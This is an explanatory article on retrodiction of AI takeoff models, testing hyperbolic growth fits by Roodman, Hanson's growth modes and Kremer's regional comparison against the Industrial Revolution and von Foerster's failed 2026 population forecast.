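# Testing AI takeoff models on past technology transitions

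## What does it mean to run an AI takeoff model backwards?

AI takeoff is the period from when AI starts to have large economic effects to when it can do nearly all human work, or more. A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will move through that period. Some of these models are systems of equations with dozens of adjustable numbers, and others are a single curve fitted to historical data. No takeoff has finished yet, so nobody can check the forecasts against one.

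But economies have gone through other major transitions, including the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution, and the arrival of steam power, electricity and computers. Running a takeoff model backwards means setting it up as if at the start of one of these transitions, giving it only information from before that point, called the cutoff date, and comparing the result with what happened. This is called retrodiction. Such checks are rare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reported that two influential models based on computing power had not undergone systematic independent replication or stress-testing.

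### Where takeoff starts and stops

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from roughly human-level AI to a system far beyond humanity's combined intellect. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists his definition alongside competing ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also measures takeoff up to superintelligence, but starts from an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer.

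Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) covers an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighted by the tasks' economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run all the AI copies needed. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

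Other definitions measure takeoff by changes outside the laboratory. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if gross world product (GWP, the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year) completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to measure how many years of progress at the old human pace physical technologies such as batteries and spacecraft make in each calendar year.

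These clocks can give different readings of the same events. Cotra describes a scenario in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes. At that point, takeoff is over by Bostrom's definition and may not have begun by Christiano's. The choice of clock also affects how well we can test a model against history. Estimates of GWP go back thousands of years, but nothing in 1780 corresponds to the passage from human-level to superhuman intelligence, so past transitions can test the economic side of a takeoff model much better than the cognitive side. However, Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth and decided against it, because AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere kept GDP from reflecting it.

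### What the models predict

Growth-curve models fit a formula to a long record of population or output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a hyperbolic formula, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Such a formula reaches infinity at a finite date, in his case around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but takes the date as a hint that the system is unstable and that some neglected factor will eventually matter. The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into growth modes, long periods with a roughly constant doubling time, each faster than the last. If the economy grew much larger over many centuries while its growth rate stayed constant, that would count against the hyperbolic curve and fit Hanson's account. A growth rate that rose slowly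 throughout the farming era would instead support the hyperbolic curve.

Structural models are meant to explain what produces the curve, especially growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a country uses 10 percent more workers and 10 percent more machines and produces 21 percent more, its TFP has risen by 10 percent. Economists calculate TFP growth as the output growth left over after accounting for changes in labour and capital, so it includes the effects of new technology, better use of existing resources and measurement errors.

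In a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, new technology comes from research:

new ideas per year = a constant × (research input)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ were 0.5, twice as many researchers would produce only 41 percent more ideas. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is below one because later ideas are harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls this fishing-out. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of ideas therefore falls as the stock of ideas grows. Steady growth needs ever more research, and in the long run ideas grow at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research input. If λ is 1 and φ is −1, research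 input has to grow by 4 percent a year for ideas to grow by 2 percent a year. A technology that improved at a steady percentage rate for decades with no increase in research would contradict the model.

AI matters to this equation because it might do the research itself. Ord considers a case, common in recent models, in which new ideas make AI more efficient and the more efficient AI does proportionally more research on the same hardware. Existing ideas then enter the equation twice, with a combined exponent of λ + φ, and growth becomes hyperbolic if the sum exceeds one. Whether a takeoff explodes or tails off can therefore depend on these two exponents, and earlier technologies are one of the few sources of evidence for their values.

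Task-based models, another structural type, split production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it below one, which makes every task essential. Suppose two tasks are equally important and the elasticity is one half. If machines raise the output of one task tenfold and the other doesn't change, total output rises by 82 percent. Even if they raise it without limit, total output only doubles, because the unchanged task is a weak link that holds back the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On his account, growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast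 majority of the weak links. A past episode in which machines took over a handful of tasks and growth jumped across the whole economy would be hard to reconcile with this account.

The main input to compute-driven models is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms let developers train the same system with half the calculations, each calculation counts double. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. His Full Takeoff Model uses the idea equation and a task-based model to work out how fast the world crosses that gap. Past technologies weren't trained, so a historical test has to examine the more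 general claims behind these models. One is that a technology's abilities rise predictably with some measurable input. The other is that a technology that helps with its own research speeds up its own improvement. Evidence against the first claim would be an input that grew by many orders of magnitude while the technology's abilities hardly changed. If machines took over much of the research and progress didn't speed up, the second claim could hold only if something else had slowed progress.

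Claims about sudden jumps often come without equations. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes too powerful for the world to control. The researcher Katja Grace proposed measuring discontinuities, advances that push some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Counting past discontinuities can show how often technologies jump. This cannot refute a claim about one unprecedented machine, but a claim that requires a very rare event should start with a low probability. The count depends on which period sets the trend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which anyone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have missed because technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth.

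### The past episodes

Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology is used in most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) takes these criteria from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, and concedes that most technologies meet each of them to some degree. Farming and the Industrial Revolution were larger changes that each involved many technologies.

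Farming spread from roughly 10,000 BCE, when the world held perhaps four million people. The Industrial Revolution began in the later eighteenth century and was well under way by 1820. Steam overlaps with it, but had its heyday in the United States only around 1870. Electricity and computers each have several possible start dates. Thomas Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, the Pearl Street power station in New York from 1882 and the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls from 1894. Large computers predicted the winner of the American presidential election in 1952, and Intel's first microprocessor came in 1971. Jovanovic and Rousseau use 1894 and 1971, because by then electricity had reached about one percent of horsepower, and computers about one percent of the capital stock, in the median industry.

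The year chosen as a technology's starting point matters a good deal in a retrodiction, because it sets the cutoff for the data the model can use. For electricity, a cutoff in 1879 leaves the model with no record of adoption, while a cutoff in 1894 gives it fifteen years of data on power stations and early motors. For computers, the candidate starting points are nineteen years apart.

### Fit, calibration and retrodiction

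A model can match the past and still be useless for forecasting. Suppose, as an invented example, that an island's output doubled four times in 930 years. The model assumes that each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. It has two adjustable numbers, the length of the first doubling and the fraction.

| Doubling | Years it really took | Model fitted to all four | Model with a cutoff after the second |
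|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 480 | 400 (known) |
| Second | 360 | 240 | 360 (known) |
| Third | 120 | 120 | 324 |
| Fourth | 50 | 60 | 292 |

A modeller who knows all four doubling times can fit them with a rule that starts at 480 years and halves the time at each step. The rule gives a total of 900 years, close to the actual 930, and would look impressive on a chart. A modeller with data up to the end of the second doubling knows just that the doubling time fell from 400 years to 360. The natural choice is then to multiply by 0.9 at each step, which forecasts 616 years for the last two doublings. They took 170, because the acceleration had barely begun by the cutoff.

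Heinz von Foerster and colleagues provided a real example in 1960, when they fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and extended it, as a joke, to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve matched nearly two thousand years of data but stopped working about a decade later. As Roodman recounts, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

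A model with more adjustable numbers is easier to fit to past data, which makes a good fit less informative. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, partly because complex models are prone to overfitting, or matching accidents in the data as well as the pattern. The choice of formula can also matter more than the fit. Ord compares two rules for how the stock of ideas grows. In the first, it grows in proportion to its current size raised to a power slightly above one. In the second, it grows in proportion to its current size times the logarithm of that size. The two can look much alike over a limited range of data, but the first reaches infinity at a finite date, while the second eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity.

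Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces known facts, and it is a common and sensible way for economists to measure things. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their task model on American data and calculate that 87 percent of TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. If their assumptions hold, that is the share of the known growth that depended on further automation. The result does not show that an economist with the same equations in 1950 would have predicted the growth, because Jones and Tonetti set the model's numbers partly from the growth itself.

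Retrodiction means fitting a model only to data from before a cutoff date, then comparing its predictions with what came next. A few authors have tried it. Roodman, for example, refitted his curve to data ending in 1700, among other cutoff dates. Hindsight can still affect the result even when the cutoff is strict, because the person who picks a hyperbolic formula for the year 1700 has usually seen the whole curve up to the present and picked the formula partly for that reason. Von Foerster's forecast is cleaner evidence because he published it before the outcome.

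A tester also has to decide whether to give the model inputs from after the cutoff. Suppose growth on the island depends on the number of inventors. The tester can withhold growth data from after the second doubling but still supply the true number of inventors for every later year. This is a useful test of whether the model has the right link between inventors and growth. But a forecaster at the time would also have had to guess the number of inventors, and could have predicted the wrong date even with the right link.

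For AI, this gap has already proved large. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, with the settings he chose, originally predicted that AI would become able to do essentially all cognitive work in 2040. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A retrodiction that supplies the true path of horsepower or transistors doesn't test how well the inputs can be predicted, and in this case updating the inputs moved the forecast by about a decade.

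## Would a hyperbolic growth model have foreseen the Industrial Revolution?

A hyperbolic growth model ties an economy's growth rate to its size:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is total output, s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and the exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, while if B is one, doubling output doubles the growth rate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates B at 0.55 for world output, with a standard error of 0.05. At that estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

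Any B above zero leads to infinite output on a definite date. To find it, write g for the growth rate. When output rises by 1 percent, g rises by B percent, so g itself grows at the rate B × g. That makes 1/g fall by exactly B every year. An economy growing at 3 percent has a 1/g of 33.3. With B at 0.55, this number reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after 33.3 ÷ 0.55 years, or about 61. In general:

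years until output becomes infinite = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

If growth starts at 3 percent a year, the first doubling takes 19 years, the next 13 and the one after that 9. Each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 61 years. If growth starts at 0.3 percent, the model's output becomes infinite after about 606 years, and at 0.2 percent after 909 years. At these slow rates, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point moves the date by about 300 years.

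Roodman uses a simple example to explain why growth would rise with an economy's size. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills within a generation, its output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, because everyone can use the same idea at once. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, so it can triple every input instead of doubling it, and output rises ninefold. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in the standard model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, because technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that output can't influence. When Roodman lets output feed back into every input, the model economy almost always accelerates or decays instead of growing steadily.

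### What the record looked like in 1700

Roodman's series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The growth rates below are averages calculated from it.

| Period | World output at the end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% |
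| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 73,640 | 3.4% |

Growth clearly sped up over twelve thousand years, but the pattern would have been much harder to see from the first six rows alone. The growth rate fell by two thirds in the first millennium CE, although the economy was larger than before. The economy was about eight times as large between 1500 and 1700 as in the last millennium BCE. With an exponent of 0.55, the growth rate would have tripled between those periods, but it rose by about half.

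Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known the right exponent and started from the growth rate of the previous two centuries. The hyperbolic formula would have projected output of $503 billion in 1820, compared with $496 billion under exponential growth. Actual output was $741 billion. The hyperbolic formula would also have put the explosion around the year 2680. At such low growth rates, the two curves barely differ over a century, and neither predicts the Industrial Revolution.

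### Roodman's rolling test

A smooth curve can't show whether a miss of that size is a failure or ordinary bad luck. Roodman therefore adds random shocks to the equation:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The left side is the change in output over a tiny step of time, dt. The first term on the right is the hyperbolic growth described above. The second, δ × Y, allows for growth or decay at a constant rate. In the last term, dW is a random draw centred on zero and σ sets how large the shocks are. Each shock changes Y, and Y drives later growth, so a plague or an early invention alters the economy's later path. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it lets him solve the equation exactly. He acknowledges that such a rigid form may misstate how random economic history has been.

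Roodman fits the constants to the whole series, then runs the equation 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs, but the runs vary so widely that staying near the middle isn't hard. In his plot of twenty of them, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. The constants also come from data that already include the Industrial Revolution.

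The rolling test is much stricter. For each date from 1600 onwards, Roodman refits the model using only earlier observations, simulates growth from the last one, and checks where actual output falls among the simulated values. For 1820, he uses data up to 1700. Actual output is at the 95th percentile, so only one run in twenty produced an economy that large. The model did not predict the early Industrial Revolution, but it included it as an unlikely outcome.

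One result at the 95th percentile is weak evidence against a model. But the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, also land above the 90th percentile, even though the model's predictions for them already took account of the faster growth before them. If the model were right, each result would have a one in ten chance of landing that high, regardless of the other results, so the chance that three particular results in a row would all do so is one in a thousand. A run of three can start in 12 places among the test's 14 results, and the chance of at least one such run is 1.1 percent. If three very low results in a row would have been just as striking, the chance doubles to about 2 percent.

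Nobody specified this pattern before looking at the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but the run falls exactly on the period a sceptic would have picked in advance. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, as it would have if the world had entered a new growth mode in Hanson's sense.

The last four results, from 1990 to 2019, are all low. The model forecast too little growth during industrialisation and, once its data included that period, too much growth afterwards. A fit to the complete series has a similar fault. If the model were right, its successive errors would be unrelated, and errors as closely related as the actual ones would occur only about seven times in a thousand.

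On the complete series, Roodman compares the hyperbola with a version of exponential growth that includes randomness, and decisively rejects the exponential. But he doesn't repeat the comparison at each cutoff date, so the test doesn't show whether a forecaster in 1700 would have done any better with the hyperbola than with a constant growth rate.

### The 2047 date

When Roodman starts his simulations from output in 2019, half of them reach infinity by 2047. The chance that a run never reaches infinity is about one in 10^69. This probability accounts only for randomness within the model, not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

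The forecast of 2047 is much earlier than the simple formula suggests. World output grew by 2.9 percent between 2018 and 2019, and with B at 0.55, the formula has output becoming infinite in the early 2080s. The simulations give an earlier date because they start from the level of output and don't use its recent growth rate. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, Roodman's fitted constants imply growth of about 7 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate.

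The date also changes as data are added. When Roodman stops the series in 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moves it to 2047. To stay on the smooth curve that leads to 2047, the world would have to produce about $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times as much as in 2019. That requires growth averaging 11 percent a year between 2019 and 2037.

Roodman offers the model as an outside view, a forecast based on long-run patterns that leaves out the particulars of the present. He lists three things the model neglects that would matter more as growth sped up. New ideas take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly. People change how much they invest and consume when their circumstances change. And production uses up energy and natural resources. When he adds a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy takes off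 and then collapses.

If the long-run pattern continues, Roodman expects another large but finite economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. The instability he sees in the system could also make output plunge. He considers it hard to know whether the slow growth of recent decades is permanent or a pause that will last about a century.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Unlike Roodman's retrodictions, the population forecast that von Foerster published in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot came before the outcome. They argued that exponential growth treats people as if they had no effect on one another. In reality people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's innovations, which speeds it up. If copying matters more, a larger population grows faster. They fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. *Global Population and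 Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene (2025)* gives its constants:

population in year t = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula divides by zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about one, so the population's growth rate is almost proportional to its size. The table compares the formula's value at the middle of each year with the population in Roodman's series.

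| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

By 1987 the forecast had already failed in the way that mattered, although it had long seemed to be doing well. The mathematician James Serrin checked it in 1975, and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it again in 1987. Both reported that the world's population was ahead of the curve, and the table shows they were right.

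The formula implies a growth rate as well as a population. The implied rate for 1968 was 1.7 percent, below the actual 2.1 percent. By 1975 the implied rate had risen to 1.9 percent, while actual growth had dropped to about 1.8 percent. In 1987 the implied rate was 2.5 percent and the actual rate was 1.7 percent. Population stayed above the curve until about 1993 only because it had built up a lead before growth slowed.

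This is why accounts of the failure give such different dates. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth (2012)* describes growth leaving the curve from the 1960s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* describes the gap becoming evident from the late 1970s, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to around 2000. A test of a forecast of accelerating growth should check the growth rate, because in this case the level stayed above the curve for about 25 years after the growth rate had peaked.

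In February 2026, nine months before the forecast date, the world had more than 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations data that the magazine Selecciones (2026) reported. The formula gives over 200 billion for that month.

The population forecast failed because a richer world no longer meant a faster-growing population. Roodman points out that for most of history new farming techniques led to more people and hardly raised living standards. In the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, so the forecast's failure doesn't refute a hyperbola for output. It does show that a model can fit two thousand years of data well and still fail when people's behaviour changes. When Roodman fits his own model to population data that include the slowdown, the median date of explosion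 moves to 2175.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the curve using data up to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He plots one divided by the population against time. On such a chart, a hyperbola with a B of one is a straight line that falls to zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The data follow a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, not throughout history as von Foerster's group had assumed. Extended forward, that line reaches zero in 2030, close to the original forecast.

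A different curve fits the data before 1700, with a much gentler slope and an explosion in the year 3130. Extended to the present, it gives 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the real number. Extended only to 1820, it gives about 650 million, compared with 1,042 million in Roodman's series. Like the rolling test on output, this suggests that a forecaster in 1700 would have badly underestimated later growth. But this test is less strict than the rolling test, because Yakovenko could see the later data when he decided where one curve should stop and the next begin.

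He also replaces the explosion with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, whereas the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The United Nations count is already above his maximum, though the comparison isn't exact because his fit uses World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. He added the peak to the formula after population had stopped following the hyperbola, so its good match with recent data is a fit rather than a successful prediction.

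### Kremer's isolated regions

A growth curve for the whole world cannot show what caused any acceleration in growth. Population, knowledge, writing, trade, cities and states all expanded over time, and any of them could have caused it. More data on the world as a whole would not solve this problem. To show that population size itself matters, a researcher needs to compare places with different populations at the same date.

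In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that more people means more potential inventors, and that a new idea can benefit everybody. For most of history, better technology let the land support more people at about the same income, and those people produced more ideas. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, then population's growth rate is too.

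He first tested this on a world population series reaching back a million years, and found that growth between one estimate and the next was higher when the starting population was larger. With data up to 1960, just before population growth began to slow, he estimated B at 1.22, as Roodman reports.

He also tested the model by comparing regions. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in Eurasia and Africa, in the Americas, in Australia, in Tasmania and on small Flinders Island north of Tasmania then had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them.

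The ranking matches the theory's prediction. Around 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Kremer placed Tasmania's technology below mainland Australia's, and on Flinders Island the population had died out. All these regions had the same number of years to develop, so the passage of time can't explain the ranking. The ranking also doesn't depend on precise estimates of output in the distant past.

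Still, there are only five regions, and they differed in climate, plants and animals as well as size. The shape of a continent may matter too. Roodman mentions Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north-south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of innovations. The ranking is also consistent with models other than hyperbolic growth. In the semi-endogenous model described earlier, a larger population also ends up with better technology, but growth settles at a steady rate if population growth is steady. Kremer's comparison supports the idea that more people produce more technology, but it doesn't provide a value for B or a reason to expect an explosion on any particular date.

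Testing the model on each region's growth history separately would be a stronger test. Roodman considered this but decided that the data weren't good enough. Eurasia dominates the world total, so fitting the model to Eurasia alone changes little. For the Americas before European contact, his main source has only seven population estimates for a span of more than eleven thousand years.

### Garfinkel's objections

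In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed the case for hyperbolic growth and criticised both the data and how economists had analysed them.

He objects to the data because nobody measured world output before modern times. Researchers infer it mainly from population and an assumed income close to subsistence. Roodman's series is an example. He sets income at $400 per person in 10,000 BCE, takes the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grows 42-fold in the series and income per person by only 17 percent. The assumption also produces at least one doubtful result. Income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the average surviving European richer.

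The population figures are rough. A database that Roodman uses as a guide gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Different authors' estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because many of the authors copied or adjusted the same earlier figures.

Roodman replies that errors in the early data hardly change his result. He already gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also tests cutting the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63 percent and the figure for 1 CE by 53 percent, with smaller cuts for later dates. This lowers B from 0.55 to 0.49 and moves the median date from 2047 to 2050. Raising the early figures by corresponding factors gives a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043. He also tries a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes by another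 method. When both series end in 2000, switching to De Long's moves the median date from 2031 to 2022.

These checks answer part of the objection by showing that the result holds if the early estimates are all too high or all too low. They don't test for errors that vary from century to century, which would matter most to someone trying to detect acceleration before 1700. De Long's series relies on many of the same population estimates, so it isn't an independent check on them.

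Garfinkel's other objection is that the result depends on the period and the method of estimation. Roodman's own alternative fits show how much the choice of period matters:

| Data used | B | Median explosion date, starting from 2019 | Share of runs from the first date that never explode |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, about one year per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
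| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, about one year per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | almost none |

B is well above zero in all four, and the dates fall within 32 years of each other. The values in the last column vary far more. With a million years of data, the model implies that the rise of civilisation was extremely unlikely. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, or that the model is incomplete and language changed how growth worked. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly to avoid that break. But if the equation's constants changed once, they could have changed again around 1700, and a forecaster before then could not have estimated the new values.

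The method also seems to matter. For population, Roodman's estimate of B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's. Kremer explained the growth rate between each pair of dates separately, whereas Roodman's equation lets each shock affect later growth. The method alone probably doesn't account for the whole gap. When Roodman applied Kremer's type of estimate to artificial histories with a known B, the results varied widely but were only 0.02 too high on average. They also used data from different periods, and only Roodman's included the recent decades of slowing population growth.

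Garfinkel focused on whether B equals one, as Kremer's theory implies, and rejected that value. He added that Kremer's main regressions show little more than that population growth has increased over time. Roodman answered that Kremer had also checked whether his errors looked random, as they should if the model is right. He also argued that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive value eventually leads to an explosion.

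That is mathematically correct, but a forecast depends heavily on the exact value of B. At 3 percent growth, the explosion is 33 years away if B is 1, 78 years away if B is 0.43 and 333 years away if B is 0.1. All four fits in the table also use data up to 2019, so they can't show what anyone could have estimated before industrialisation. Roodman's rolling test can show this, but its procedure often fails to converge on an estimate until the data reach about 1500.

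## Was the Industrial Revolution a change of regime?

Roodman's hyperbola forecast too little growth for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and he suspected that the world economy had stopped following its earlier pattern. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution was a change of regime, meaning that the economy began to follow a different equation, or the same equation with different constants. In that case, a forecaster who knew every growth rate before 1700 could still have missed what came next.

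World output totals don't show whether the Industrial Revolution was a change of regime. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, reports a very crude check, a chart of doubling times against output, on which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. AI Impacts has no considered view on the question. Industry also reached different countries at different times over more than a century, so a sharp break in each country would look gradual in the world total. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* raises doubts about the early data that leave both readings possible.

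### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output with a handful of exponentials. Hanson started from Brad De Long's estimates and replaced the oldest ones with newer population figures of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting series has 54 data points.

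His simpler version adds the modes together. Each grows at its own constant rate from the beginning, and a fast one barely shows in the total until it has grown large. He prefers the other version, in which each transition can be sharp or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Became largest | Doubling time, flexible version | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | start of data | 224,000 years | start of data |
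| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The simple sum is hard to believe if taken literally. Roodman objects that it implies the forces behind every later revolution were already at work among our ape-like ancestors. If the industrial sector had always doubled every 15 years and was worth a trillion dollars a year in 1903, it would have been worth one dollar a year around 1300. Hanson offers a more plausible reading, in which a faster mode can't begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

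He also couldn't find a good interpretation for the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows. The flexible version does without it by combining an old mode X and a new mode Y like this:

total output = (X^a + Y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A large a makes the economy switch almost at once to the faster mode, and an a near zero makes the change very slow. At any moment, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is Y^a ÷ (X^a + Y^a). Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming, so farming's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. He estimates a at 0.094 for the change to industry, so the same rise takes about 430 years, or 68 of industry's doubling times.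 He thinks the two changes differed because farmers and hunters competed for land and workers, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

Both versions fit the data well, with average errors of 1.8 percent for the sum and 1.7 percent for the flexible version. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's versions each have eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for the hyperbola, so they should fit better.

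To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth about as much as the earlier ones did. In the flexible version, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the simple sum gives a doubling time from about 18 days to four years. So two versions that fit the past about equally well can give next doubling times that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Earlier the same year, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had predicted a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years.

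The predicted dates are no firmer. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the flexible version puts the start of the next growth mode in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper. He gets 2067 or 2075 by counting only the growth of the dominant mode. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts the forecast as a reasonable best guess, but points out that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

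Hanson ran one retrodiction, using data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and De Long's figures show a 37-fold increase. The prediction is impressive because it required faster growth than the late nineteenth century had seen. The flexible version predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that his model is better at estimating growth rates than dates. Because industrialisation was already well under way in 1900, the test shows that the model could follow a transition in progress, but not that it could have predicted one beforehand.

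The years since 2000 provide another test. The flexible version, which Hanson prefers, implies that growth should have risen from about 5.1 percent a year in 2000 to 5.7 percent in 2020 as the slow transition to industry continued. Output would have multiplied by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series it only doubled. The comparison is rough because De Long's series has somewhat faster modern growth than Roodman's. Still, growth slowed during a period when the flexible version implies it should have sped up.

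### A forecaster in 1700

Hanson's estimates allow a rough test with a cutoff in 1700, though he didn't try one himself. A forecaster at that date would have had one earlier transition between economic modes to learn from. In the flexible version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and farming then grew 246 times as fast. If the next transition repeated both numbers, farming would last 8.9 doublings of 909 years each, or about 8,100 years, and the next mode would take over around the year 3230. Its doubling time would be 909 ÷ 246, or 3.7 years. The simple sum gives the year 2780 and a doubling time of 3.2 years.

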